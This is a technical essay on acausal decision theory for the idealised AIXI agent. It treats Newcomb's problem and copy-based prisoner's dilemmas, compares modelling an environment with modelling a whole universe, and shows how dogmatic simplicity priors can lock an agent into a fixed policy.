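# Acausal Decision Theory for Universal Agents in the AIXI Framework

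## AIXI, and how its world can depend on it acausally

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. At first it knows only that some computer program could simulate its world, and it acts to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter published the model in 2000 and argued in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a limit for thinking about agents that computers can run. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

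Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. AIXI gives a complete answer for worlds where the agent's choices matter only through what they cause. But if a world contains an exact copy of the agent, the agent can infer from its own choice what the copy will choose, although neither choice causes the other. Acausal decision theory deals with such choices. AIXI is useful for studying them because every part of it is explicit, so one can see which part fails.

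### The loop of actions and percepts

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the record of all actions and percepts before step $t$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor might supply the reward.

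A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Put a policy and an environment together and they generate a history, taking turns:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

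The environment takes each action as an outside input and assigns probabilities only to the observations and rewards that follow. The lack of probabilities for actions causes nearly all the problems that come up later.

The agent wants reward over the long run, and an endless sum of rewards may be infinite. So each reward gets a discount weight $\gamma_k$, and the weights add up to a finite total. With geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1; at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that it can expect from here on, divided by the weight that remains so that it stays between 0 and 1:

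$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big), \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

If the agent knew its environment, the rest would be planning: find the policy with the highest value. AIXI doesn't know its environment.

### Weighing every computable environment

AIXI's answer is to keep all the candidates and weight them by simplicity. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. A million zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since no program does much better than to spell them out. The same measure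 applies to environments through the programs that compute them, and AIXI gives environment $\nu$ the starting weight

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. This is the simplicity prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who devised it for prediction. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to two old maxims: Epicurus's advice to discard no hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham's preference for the simple ones.

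There is a complication. A program that is supposed to produce percepts may run forever without printing the next one, and no algorithm can sort the programs that will keep going from those that won't. The list therefore has to include defective environments, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one:

$$\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a_t) \le 1$$

A function of this kind is a semimeasure. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its own chance of dying at that step. It proves that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to a chance of entering a state that gives zero reward forever. Under this interpretation, the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its environment is safe, whatever the true danger. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal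 Artificial Intelligence*, find it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, meaning only that the hypothesis has stopped making predictions.

One of their examples shows that the choice of reading can change the agent's decisions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the percept arrives. With discount weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has an unnormalized value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward would change no decision if probabilities summed to one, but here it makes action 1 worth −1 and action 2 worth 0. The agent now chooses action 2, because ending the interaction is no worse than continuing it. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 prevents this reversal, but it also implicitly assumes that stopping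 is the worst possible outcome.

With the weights and the semimeasures in place, the agent predicts with a Bayesian mixture, the weighted average of all the environments on the list:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "the probability of these percepts when someone feeds in these actions". After each percept the weights change by Bayes's rule, so $\nu$ gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The same definition works for any countable class of environments and any positive weights, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states it in that general form. AIXI (a way of writing AI$\xi$) is the agent that follows the optimal policy for $\xi$ when the class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below and the weights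 follow the simplicity prior.

### The action rule, read term by term

Written out for an agent that plans up to a last step $m$, the rule is:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big(\gamma_t r_t + \cdots + \gamma_m r_m\big)\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over programs $p$ that, when fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. This sum is the mixture $\xi$ again, up to a constant factor, with programs in place of environments. Because the percepts include those the agent has already received, the sum excludes any program that contradicts the past. *Intuitive explanation of AIXI* describes all of AIXI's learning as this deletion of programs. The bracket in the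 middle holds the discounted reward along one possible future. On the left, the sums average over what the environment might do and the maxima pick the best of what the agent might do, step by step from the end back to the present. For an agent with no last step, $m$ goes to infinity.

(A program that falls silent before step $m$ earns nothing in this formula, even for rewards that it paid earlier. The value function above credits each reward as it arrives. The two agree whenever probabilities sum to one.)

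As a small example, suppose only two programs fit the history so far and the agent can press left or right.

| Program | Length | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $p_2$ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.3 | 1 |

The weights are four to one, so the agent gives $p_1$ a probability of 0.8 and $p_2$ a probability of 0.2. If one step remains, left is worth 0.3 and right is worth $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so the agent presses left.

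With two steps left and no discounting, the best first action changes to right. If pressing right gives a reward of 0, then $p_2$ is ruled out, and the best second action is left, for 0.3. If the reward is 1, then $p_1$ is ruled out, and pressing right again gives another 1. The expected total is $0.8 \times (0 + 0.3) + 0.2 \times (1 + 1) = 0.64$. Pressing left first gives 0.3 under either program, so the agent learns nothing and will press left again, for a total of 0.6. The agent explores without a separate instruction to do so because it plans over both steps, and what it learns from the first press can improve its second action.

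The probabilities changed only when the reward came in. After the press but before the percept, $p_1$ was still at 0.8. This is correct if actions come from outside the world. But if agents like this one tended to press right in worlds run by $p_2$ in particular, the press would be evidence for $p_2$, and AIXI has no way to update on it.

### What AIXI learns, and why no computer can run it

AIXI's main guarantee concerns prediction. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and suppose that it is in the class. Then it has some positive weight $w(\mu)$, and whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows,

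$$\xi^\pi(h) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(h) \quad\text{for every history } h$$

One distribution dominates another if it assigns every history a probability that is at least a fixed positive fraction of the other's, as is the case here. An agent has a grain of truth if its mixture dominates the distribution that generates its history. Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962 that the mixture's predictions about the whole future then converge to the true ones with probability one. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this result requires little of the environment, which need not be stable or repetitive and may contain other agents that are themselves learning. The total prediction error has a bound proportional to $\log(1/w(\mu))$, which under the simplicity prior is the description length of the true environment, so the agent learns simple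 environments quickly.

The guarantee covers only the history that the agent actually produces. As Leike points out, the agent learns the value of its own policy, but it may never learn the value of actions that it doesn't take. In the two-program example, with geometric discounting over an endless future, pressing right as an experiment is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.42. A more impatient agent presses left forever. Its predictions are perfect and the theorem holds, but if $p_2$ is the true program, the agent forgoes 0.7 of reward at every step. AIXI is also optimal in the other sense, because it achieves the highest expected reward on average over all its environments, weighted by its own prior. But it can still do badly in the environment it is actually in.

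AIXI is also uncomputable. A program can approximate the values of the mixture $\xi$ with ever better lower bounds, though it can never determine how close it has come. AIXI's choices are harder to compute, and Leike shows that no program can approximate them even in the limit. Approximation in the limit is possible for an agent that only has to choose actions within some small margin of the best. Hutter's own substitute, AIXI*tl*, considers only agents of length up to $l$ and computing time up to $t$ per step. It takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$, which is finite but far too long to be practical.

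For the present subject, what matters about uncomputability is where it puts AIXI. Its class contains environments that a program can approach from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is not of that kind. An environment with a second AIXI in it is therefore missing from the list. So is any environment that runs the agent's own computation. In such a world the agent has no assurance of a grain of truth, and the convergence theorem no longer applies. (A device called a reflective oracle can repair this.)

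### An agent outside its world

Hutter modeled the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share an input tape and an output tape. Each also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. This setup assumes that the environment gets information about the agent only through the agent's actions, and that nothing in the environment can change how the agent computes.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons without considering that the game might be simulating them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the same comparison in *Embedded Agency*. Their player, Alexei, can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about himself. They contrast him with Emmy, who is "playing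 real life". She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and is smaller than they are, and her own action is one of the facts about the world that she is trying to predict.

Alexei's situation fairly describes that of a program that plays chess or Go. It no longer fits when the world contains information about the agent that did not pass through the agent's actions. A copy of the agent contains such information, as do a predictor that has read its source code and the machine that runs it. That machine can also fail or overwrite the agent's program.

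### Dependence without causation

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, state what these situations share. Let $s$ be some hidden fact about the world and $a$ an action that does not cause $s$. There is acausal dependence between them when

$$P(s \mid a) \ne P(s)$$

In words, learning that the agent takes the action changes the probability of the fact. A common cause is enough to create this link. Their example is somebody who looks at cat pictures online, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence that the air in the room is bad. Prediction creates the same link, even if the predictor isn't very good. Employers guess whether their staff are trustworthy, and parents guess what their children are up to. If the stakes are high, any accuracy better than chance can be enough to matter.

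The most famous case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and first published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already predicted the choice, and has put in the million only if it predicted that the agent would take the opaque box alone. The agent knows all this. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes two seemingly valid arguments that Nozick found. The first is that agents who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty, so one should take only the opaque box. The second is that the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more, so one should take both.

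The second case is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues write that if the players are identical copies of one program in identical situations, classical game theory still prescribes defection, while an agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects its copy to match it, and so cooperates. That argument depends heavily on the copy being exact. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) concludes that players who know little about how the other decides are right to defect.

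Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory disagree about what to do with such a link. The evidential theory weighs the hidden fact by $P(s \mid a)$, and so chooses the action that it would be the best news to learn one had taken. The causal theory weighs it by $P(s)$, on the ground that an action under one's own control should not alter one's opinion of things that it cannot affect. So the first takes one box and cooperates with its copy, and the second takes both boxes and defects. Defenders of the evidential theory point out that their agents get the million. Defenders of the causal theory reply that the predictor rewards a disposition, and that once the boxes are full, giving up the \$1,000 gains nothing. They can add that refusing to look at cat pictures, so as not to get bad news about the air, does not improve the air. Philosophers have not settled the question. In a 2009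 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) rejects both theories, holding that they get the causal structure of the problem wrong.

AIXI's definition does not settle whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem, even though its actions enter the environment from outside, which looks causal. An environment has to give the probability of finding the million after each action. One program might fill the box before reading the action, which makes taking two boxes the better choice. Another, equally legitimate, might read the action first and then produce a percept to match it, which favours taking one. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that if a theory starts from a fixed probability of outcomes for each action,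 somebody has to supply those probabilities, and in Newcomb's problem it is unclear which are right.

### The choices a designer faces

Anyone who wants a universal agent for a world with copies and predictors in it has to decide several things that AIXI either fixes by assumption or leaves out:

- What a hypothesis describes. It can be an environment, which waits for actions, or a universe: a probability distribution over whole histories that generates the agent's actions along with its percepts.
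- How much weight each hypothesis gets at the start, and on which reference machine one measures its length.
- Which actions and policies the agent may consider at all.
- What an action counts as evidence for. It might be nothing beyond its effects, or hidden facts too, and the evidence might be the next action alone or the whole plan.
- Whether the agent updates on what it has seen and then chooses, or chooses one policy in advance and keeps to it.
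- Whether the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses, so that it can have a grain of truth about a world that contains it.
- How many steps ahead it plans, and whether it counts on its later self to carry out the plan.

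## Modelling an environment or a whole universe

The first choice on that list is whether a hypothesis describes an environment, as in AIXI, or a whole universe. This choice matters less than one might expect in the usual form of Newcomb's problem, but a great deal if the agent can look into the box before choosing.

### What an environment can express

In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the agent learns what it has won only after it acts. So "one box pays \$1,000,000 and both boxes pay \$1,000" is a short, lawful environment. The payments follow this simple rule however the predictor works, even if it scans the agent's hardware or runs an uncomputable simulation of AIXI.

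AIXI can therefore learn to take one box from repeated play. Suppose that $N$ rounds remain, that AIXI values the total winnings, and that only two programs still fit the past. In one the opaque box is always empty, and in the other it is full exactly when AIXI takes only that box. Taking one box a single time shows which program is correct. Compared with taking both boxes, this loses \$1,000 if the box is always empty, but gains \$999,000 in every remaining round if the contents match the action. So AIXI tries taking one box if the odds on the matching program are better than 1 to $999N$, or about one in a million with a thousand rounds to go.

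A longer list of programs slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Suppose AIXI took both boxes in the first round and has taken one box ever since. The program "empty in round one, full afterwards" also fits that record, and under that program AIXI should now take both. If AIXI does, it finds the box empty and discards the program. A program that fills the box without reading the action can keep fitting the record only if it reproduces AIXI's choices in some other way, whereas a program that matches the box to the action needs only that one rule.

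People disagree about what AIXI does in a single round. In informal debates, those who expect it to take both boxes point out that an experienced AIXI has seen a lot of ordinary physics, in which the contents of a closed box stay put. In the shortest programs that fit this experience, the box is filled before AIXI acts. AIXI therefore evaluates both actions against the same contents, and taking both boxes always yields \$1,000 more. Having watched the predictor succeed with a thousand other players doesn't change this. A program can model those successes as having a common cause, since each player's character produces both the choice and the prediction. But AIXI's own action is an input to the program, so nothing in the program causes it.

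Those on the other side reply that a program can also read the action before it settles the contents, as long as no percept before the action depends on it. They add that the agent in Newcomb's problem believes, by stipulation, that the predictor is reliable. An AIXI that believed this about its own choice would already have most of its weight on programs in which the contents match the action, so it would take one box.

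A short calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Let $q$ be the weight of programs in which the contents match the action, and $f$ the weight of programs in which the box is full regardless. In the rest it is empty regardless. For a single round,

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(q+f), \qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,f$$

AIXI takes one box when $q$ is above 0.001, whatever $f$ is. Under the simplicity prior, a program about ten bits longer than its rivals gets about a thousandth of their weight. If the matching rule has to be a special exception for AIXI's own box, it would probably need more than ten extra bits. But if AIXI has watched other people play, "the box matches the choice" might be the shortest rule that covers everyone, including AIXI. Whether AIXI takes one box therefore depends on the reference machine and on what AIXI has seen.

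### What no environment can express

In the variant that Everitt and colleagues call Newcomb with Looking, the agent sees the contents before it chooses. The contents are part of the percept $e_{t-1}$, and the choice is the next action $a_t$. An environment assigns that percept the probability $\nu(e_{t-1} \mid h_{<t-1}a_{t-1})$, which does not depend on $a_t$. Hutter lets percepts depend on past events in any way, but never on future actions.

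AIXI assumes that a full box will stay full whatever it does next, so it takes both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, and AIXI collects \$1,000. Repeating the game helps only if the predictor relies on AIXI's past choices. "The box is full if the agent left the \$1,000 last time" is a valid environment. In it, AIXI will leave the \$1,000 so that the box is full in the next round, except in the last round, when it takes both.

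The defective environments on AIXI's list create one odd loophole. A program can show a full box and then stop producing output forever if the agent takes both boxes. The percept still doesn't depend on the later action, but taking both now earns nothing. In a single round with a full box in view, AIXI leaves the \$1,000 if such programs have more than about a thousandth of the weight, so the exception must again add less than about ten bits to the program's length. This loophole is a poor substitute for a hypothesis in which the predictor foresaw the choice.

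A second limit arises when the payoff depends on how likely the agent thought it was to make each choice. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes a game with $n$ closed boxes. A predictor works out the probability that the agent assigns to choosing each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$. The agent knows the rule, so it can work out where the prize is. Yet it assigns a probability of at least $1-1/n$ to picking a wrong box. Hoang concludes that an agent that is uncertain what it will choose cannot guarantee that it will make the choice it would itself rate best.

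The theorem does not apply to AIXI because the AIXI framework excludes the game. Hoang points out that an environment's reward for an action cannot depend on the agent's policy or on the agent's uncertainty about its choice. AIXI's expected reward is therefore a weighted average of the rewards for each action, so AIXI never gains by choosing at random.

Randomising might help in the real game. In a two-box example, the predictor knows the agent's true probability $p$ of choosing the first box. It puts the prize in the first box if $p$ is at most 1/2, and in the second otherwise. An agent that tosses a fair coin wins half the time, while one that always picks the same box never wins. AIXI's rule still gives an agent no reason to prefer the coin.

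### Universes and the two conversions

Meulemans and colleagues propose hypotheses that generate the agent's actions as well as its percepts. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to every history, whether it breaks off after a percept or after an action:

$$\lambda(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \lambda(a_k \mid h_{<k})\;\lambda(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

This has the same form as the formula for a policy interacting with an environment, except that both factors come from a single hypothesis. The history is still that of one agent. Any other agents, including copies of it, are part of the process that generates its percepts.

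A universe can describe Newcomb with Looking. For example, the box might be full half the time, with the agent leaving the \$1,000 in 99% of cases when it is full and taking both in 99% of cases when it is empty. The percept then carries information about the later action, but the agent's decision rule determines whether it uses that information. An agent that looks first and then conditions only on its next action still takes both, because it has already seen the contents.

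To choose an action, an agent needs to know what would follow each option, so it has to extract an environment from its universes. Wyeth and Hutter define one conversion in each direction. The first, called env, keeps a joint distribution's probabilities for percepts and drops those for actions:

$$\mathrm{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\lambda(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

The second, dual, combines a policy with an environment to give a distribution over whole histories, $\mathrm{dual}(\nu,\pi) = \nu^\pi$. Combining a universe's environment with the action probabilities that env dropped always recovers the original universe. These probabilities are needed because universes that differ only in how the agent behaves all convert to the same environment.

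The first conversion also fails if a universe gives some action zero probability. For example, if the agent always presses a button in universe $\lambda$, then the probability of light given that it doesn't press is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Individual universes on the list can have this problem as long as the mixture gives every finite history and every action a positive probability. This condition is called the grain of uncertainty. Meulemans and colleagues note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

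### What counts as evidence about the world

Let $\rho$ be the mixture of all universes, each with its prior weight. It contains both a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and a prediction of the next percept, $\rho(e \mid ha)$. The important difference from AIXI is in how the weights change. After each event, Bayes's rule multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by a factor:

| Event | Factor for an environment $\nu$ | Factor for a universe $\lambda$ |
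|---|---|---|
| The agent takes action $a$ | 1 (no change) | $\lambda(a \mid h)\,/\,\rho(a \mid h)$ |
| Percept $e$ arrives | $\nu(e \mid ha)\,/\,\xi(e \mid ha)$ | $\lambda(e \mid ha)\,/\,\rho(e \mid ha)$ |

Environments gain or lose weight only through percepts. Universes also gain weight when the agent does what they gave a high probability.

For example, suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone, and then a lamp either lights or stays dark. The button isn't connected to the lamp, so pressing it doesn't change the probability that the lamp lights. In universe A, the agent presses with probability 0.9 and the lamp lights with probability 0.9. In universe B, both probabilities are 0.1. Each universe has a prior weight of one half.

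Under the mixture of universes, the agent presses and the lamp lights with probability $\tfrac12(0.81)+\tfrac12(0.01)=0.41$, and it presses at all with probability 0.5. So

$$\rho(\text{light}\mid\text{press}) = \frac{0.41}{0.5} = 0.82, \qquad \rho(\text{light}\mid\text{no press}) = \frac{0.09}{0.5} = 0.18$$

If we instead convert each universe to an environment before mixing, pressing no longer changes the weights, and the probability of light is $\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.1)=0.5$ with or without a press. The result therefore depends on the order of the two operations. This example is the $\epsilon=0.1$ case of a general counterexample by Meulemans and colleagues, in which the unlikely outcomes have probability $\epsilon$. Mixing the universes first gives light a probability of $1-2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ after a press, which approaches 1 as $\epsilon$ shrinks, while mixing environments always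 gives one half.

The two agents also learn different things from the same events:

| What has happened | Weight of A, environments | Weight of A, universes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The agent pressed | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| It pressed and the lamp lit | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| It pressed and the lamp stayed dark | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If light is worth 1, the agent that models environments won't pay anything to press the button, but the agent that models universes will pay up to $0.82-0.18=0.64$, even though the button does nothing. This seems less absurd if something links the press to the light. For example, the lamp could show whether a second machine from the same production line has pressed its own button. An outsider who saw the first machine press would then be right to expect light. It is much less clear that the machine should treat its own press as evidence in the same way, and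 evidential and causal decision theories disagree about this.

Meulemans and colleagues think that such links are common. Agents may be linked by a common cause such as a shared origin, as with AI systems built on the same base model or organisms with the same genes. The common cause may also be a similar task, for which the agents separately arrive at the same solution.

Counting actions as evidence can also lead the agent to the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the true lamp lights only 10% of the time, and the agent plays repeatedly with A and B as its only hypotheses. It presses every time, since pressing always favours A. Each press or lit lamp multiplies the odds on A by 9, and each dark lamp divides them by 9. Ten typical rounds contain ten presses, nine dark lamps and one lit lamp, so the odds grow by a factor of $9^{10-9+1}=81$. The agent becomes certain of A and keeps expecting the lamp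 to light 90% of the time. An agent that counted only percepts would settle on B and predict the lamp correctly.

The list of hypotheses is at fault, because neither A nor B matches the true universe, in which the agent always presses and the lamp is usually dark. AIXI needs a true hypothesis about its environment, but an agent that models universes needs a single true hypothesis that covers both its environment and its own actions, which is harder to supply.

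### When a universe model makes no difference

In the lamp example, the prior does the work by tying eager agents to bright lamps. Meulemans and colleagues make this precise for universes that give every history and action a positive probability. Each such universe splits in exactly one way into a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, so a prior over universes is a joint prior $w(\pi,\nu)$. The prior is uncoupled if

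$$w(\pi,\nu) = w(\pi)\,w(\nu)$$

for every pair, and coupled otherwise. Their Proposition 3.17 states that, with an uncoupled prior, an agent that plans optimally with universes behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that plans with environments.

The proof takes one line. With an uncoupled prior, the mixture separates into a sum over policies and a sum over environments:

$$\rho(h_{<t}) = \Big(\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\prod_{k<t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\Big)\Big(\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\Big)$$

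Dividing $\rho(h_{<t}a_te_t)$ by $\rho(h_{<t}a_t)$ gives the prediction for the next percept. The first bracket is the same in both and cancels, leaving the ordinary mixture of environments.

In the lamp example, we can uncouple the agent from the lamp by adding the two missing combinations, an eager agent with a dim lamp and a reluctant agent with a bright one, and giving all four universes a weight of 1/4. A press still shows that the agent is probably eager. But eager agents now have bright and dim lamps equally often, so the probability of light stays at 0.5.

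Wyeth and Hutter find the same for the full list of hypotheses. If the simplicity prior applies to policies and environments separately, and the weights multiply, env gives back AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. They also consider applying the prior to joint distributions and converting each one before mixing, as in the calculation that gave 0.5 for the lamp. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's. It also dominates the mixture obtained by mixing before converting, because the universal mixture of joint distributions is itself one of the distributions being converted. They remark that it seems to give some weight to both causal and evidential reasoning, but adjusts those weights by causal standards.

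Replacing environments with universes does not change an optimal planner's behaviour unless the prior is also coupled. Even coupling may not be enough, because Meulemans and colleagues report some strongly coupled priors that make the same predictions as the uncoupled version. According to them, a simplicity prior over universes is always coupled. An optimal planner ignores its self-model because it chooses its later actions afresh. However, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead and uses its self-model for the rest can be affected by its prior over policies even when that prior is uncoupled.

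When a universe drawn at random from the prior generates the history, the coupled mixture predicts it at least as well, on average, as the uncoupled one. For the lamp, the average advantage is about 0.32 bits in the first round and at most one bit in total. But this average is over histories in which the universe picks the actions. When the agent picks them by planning, it may produce a history that was unlikely under every universe in its mixture, as the agent that pressed every time did.

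### The objection that one environment would do

One objection is that a universe may be just a roundabout way to write down an environment. The agent plans using only its predictions $\rho(e \mid ha)$, which have the form of an environment $\nu_\rho$. An ordinary agent with $\nu_\rho$ as its only hypothesis will therefore make the same choices in every situation.

Meulemans and colleagues accept the equivalence, and for agents that only plan optimally, they call the difference "mainly philosophical". But they reply that the two agents hold different beliefs. The rewritten agent is certain of its environment, while the original is unsure which universe it lives in. This matters for an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a hypothesis at random according to the weights and follows the best policy for it for a while. In the lamp example, a Thompson-sampling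 agent would sometimes act as if A were true and sometimes as if B were. The rewritten agent has only one hypothesis to draw. They leave the study of such exploring agents to later work.

They also argue that the rewriting hides the reason for the predictions. In the lamp's case, $\nu_\rho$ is an environment in which pressing the button raises the chance of light from 18% to 82%, as if the button were wired to the lamp. The program that reads AIXI's action before filling Newcomb's box is the same kind of environment. Both give the right probabilities for an agent with a coupled prior, but they model a common cause as an effect of the action. A designer who starts from environments has to invent such a fictitious mechanism for each case, whereas one who starts from universes gets the correlation from the prior.

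For the universal agent, the rewriting may also produce an environment that isn't among AIXI's hypotheses. Those hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below. The universal mixture over joint distributions has this property, but env divides one such probability by another, and a program that can only raise its estimates of both has no lower bound for the ratio. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate the resulting environment. If they are right, that environment isn't among AIXI's hypotheses, since the mixture dominates all of them. An ordinary agent could still adopt it as its only hypothesis.

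## How a simplicity prior can mislead the agent

A simplicity prior can mislead an agent in two ways. A bad choice of programming language can permanently determine the agent's behaviour, whatever its world is like. Even with a sensible language, some short programs may describe universes whose intelligent inhabitants try to influence anyone who relies on the prior.

### Why the programming language matters more for acting than for predicting

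A program that is short in one language may be long in another. In AIXI, the reference machine $U$ determines the language, and $U$ can be any universal Turing machine. Different machines give different priors and predictions, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out, so it is hard to call any one of these priors objective.

For a predictor, the difference is limited. Suppose an interpreter that runs $U$'s programs on another machine $U'$ takes $c$ bits. Then

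$$K_{U'}(x) \le K_U(x) + c$$

for every $x$, because one can always put the interpreter in front of the old program. The switch costs the true hypothesis at most a factor of about $2^c$ in weight, and it adds only a constant to the bound on the total prediction error. Data keep arriving whatever the predictor believes, so they eventually outweigh a bad start. (This is true of the ideal predictor. Computable approximations to it do not always converge.)

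An agent may never see the evidence that would correct a bad prior, because it learns only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this effect can be permanent, so AIXI is not guaranteed to recover from a bad prior.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and AIXI's ordinary mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that gives percepts the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first action that $\pi$ would not take, the reward is zero for ever. This environment is on AIXI's list, since a program can compute $\pi$ and approach $\xi$ from below. They then mix the two, with some small positive number $\varepsilon$:

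$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment still has a positive weight, so $\xi'$, like $\xi$, is a universal mixture. Using $\xi'$ amounts to measuring program length on a machine for which $\nu$ has a very short program. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that an agent with this prior follows $\pi$ as long as it expects a value above $\varepsilon$ from doing so, where the maximum possible value is 1.

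The proof compares what the agent expects from obeying and from deviating. As long as it obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give each percept the same probability, so Bayes's rule never shifts weight from one to the other. The weight of $\nu$ stays at

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which is about 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Obeying is worth exactly what $\pi$ is worth under the ordinary mixture. Deviating earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.0099.

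The agent in the earlier example could press left for a certain reward of 0.3 or try right, which might give 1. A patient AIXI tries right. But if it has a dogmatic prior for "always press left", it expects 0.3 from left and less than 0.01 from right, so it presses left forever. Because it never presses right, it never receives a percept that counts against its low estimate for right.

The same change of prior hardly affects a predictor. The new mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least 1/200 of the probability that the old one gave it, so the change adds fewer than eight bits to the predictor's total log loss over its lifetime.

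The results can be worse than chance. Leike and Hutter consider a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI gets a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would get half. In a choice among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at any machine that gives some reward. AIXI deviates from the prior's policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

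A prior can also make an agent that plans only up to a last step $m$ indifferent to everything it could do. The prior comes from an altered machine, on which the first $m$ bits of each program form a mask that flips some of the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. All masks have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of percepts. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

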